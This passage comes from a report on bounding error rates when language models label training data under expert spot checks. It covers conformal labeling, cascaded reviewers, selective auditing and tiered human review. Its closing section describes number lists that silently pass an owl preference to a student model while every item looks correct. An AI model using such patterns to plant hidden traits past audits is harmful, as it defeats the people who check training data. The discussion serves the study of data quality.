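In one test, GPT-4o judged whether news headlines treat global warming as a serious concern, and 24.8% of its labels were wrong. Candès and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the labels in the finished dataset would be wrong. Over 1,000 repetitions, experts had to label about 72% of the headlines on average, and in 95% of the repetitions no more than 4.57% of the finished dataset was wrong.

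The error rate from a fixed cut-off was much less predictable. Keeping every label for which GPT-4o stated an uncertainty below 10% would have saved 62.5% of the expert labels, but 10.1% of the dataset would have been mislabelled. A 5% cut-off would have saved 25.1% of the expert labels, with less than 1% of the dataset mislabelled. Finding these error rates in advance would have required some expert labels.

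The experts' labels count as correct, so all the errors are in the 28% of headlines that GPT-4o labelled alone. That makes the 4.57% look less reassuring, because about one in six of those headlines could be labelled wrongly. If the errors have something in common, such as a style of headline that GPT-4o mislabels with high confidence, the student could learn the mistake.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but poor scores reduce the number of expert labels saved. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is confident and always wrong about one group of items, and unsure but always right about another. Experts would then label the whole second group without correcting any errors. Using several models can save more labels. On the task of judging the political leaning of articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet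 alone saved 8%, but sending each article to the more suitable model saved 42%.

The second rate, the share of unchecked labels that are wrong, is usually more relevant to a developer who wants to train on those labels. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents Conformal Labeling, a method that limits this rate. It uses a small expert-labelled set to identify the model's mistakes, then accepts a new label only if the model's confidence in it is higher than its confidence in nearly all of those mistakes. The exact cut-off depends on how often the model is wrong. With a 5% limit on a set of hard mathematical problems, 4.72% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another selection method. The limit applies to the average over many uses, so a single dataset can exceed it. The expert-labelled items must also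 come from the same source as the rest.

Developers can also put a stronger model between the cheap, fast one and the experts. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two cut-offs to send the least certain items to people and the ones in between to a slower reasoning model. With a 5% error limit on MATH-500, the average error was 4.0% and the method saved 78.5% of the cost of using experts for everything. The method of Candès and colleagues saved 70.9% with the fast model and 67.2% with the reasoning model. All these savings leave out the expert labels needed to set the cut-offs. They also depend on pricing an expert label at 32,768 tokens of model output, which is surely too low a price for a mathematician's work.

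These three methods assume that the sample represents the items the developer will label, which fails if the teacher changes halfway through. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, avoid this assumption by continuing the random checks throughout. Experts review every item whose confidence falls below a threshold, plus a random few of the others, and the threshold moves whenever they find an error. The method limits the third rate, the share of the model's errors that go undetected.

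Suppose the limit is 10% and experts spot-check 5% of the confident items. Each error they find in a spot check represents about 20 errors, 19 of which escaped, so the threshold rises by 17 steps. Each error they find below the threshold lowers it by only a tenth of a step. Over time, these movements balance when about 10% of the errors escape, no matter how the teacher behaves or how bad its confidence scores are.

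The weakness is that the method learns only from errors. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaped errors differs from the limit by at most:

(1/η + 1/γ) / N

Here η is the size of one step, γ is the spot-check rate and N is the expected number of errors. With steps of 0.01 and spot checks of 5%, the expression equals 120/N. After 1,000 errors, the share that escaped could be 12 percentage points above the limit, and guaranteeing that it is within one point takes 12,000 errors. If 1.4% of a teacher model's pairs were wrong, it would have to write more than 850,000 pairs to produce that many errors. Larger steps tighten the guarantee but make the threshold fluctuate more. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem with rare errors and offer a different measure for that case.

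*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) also uses continuing random checks, to label cell types. It limits the long-run error among the unchecked items as well as in the whole stream, which is closer to what a developer of training data needs.

All of these methods need a score that separates doubtful items from safe ones. A solver or proof checker doesn't provide one, because it only accepts, rejects or fails to decide. A developer could use the share of judge models that approve the wording, or the share of independent attempts that reach the stored answer. A poorly chosen score would send more items to the experts but wouldn't weaken the guarantee.

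### Fixing the amount of review by type of evidence

*Verification tiers and provenance for synthetic data*, a developer's description of a tool called AnyData, gives a simpler rule based on four tiers of data. In the first two tiers, where code passes its tests or a program can recompute the answer, people review items only to calibrate the system. Human review is compulsory in the other two, where the evidence is agreement between models or methods, or where quality is a matter of opinion. The tool will not start if someone sets the share for human review to zero in either of these.

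The rule prevents a model from being the only judge of its own work, and it is easy to enforce. But the type of evidence alone doesn't show how much review the data needs. Programs computed the answers to both kinds of VeRA question, but experts accepted every question of one kind while a quarter of the other kind failed.

A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 pairs means reading 50, and if none contain errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Reviewing 5% of 100,000 pairs means reading 5,000, and a clean result lowers that limit to 0.06%, which is more precision than most developers need. Choosing the acceptable error rate first and calculating the number of reviews from it works better.

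### Harm that no count of wrong items can limit

An audit of this kind counts faulty items, so it can't limit harm from a pattern across individually acceptable items. Reviewers could check 2,995 of the number lists that give a student model a preference for owls, find every one correct and truthfully report an error rate below 0.1%. To detect the preference, they would have to test the whole dataset or a student trained on it.
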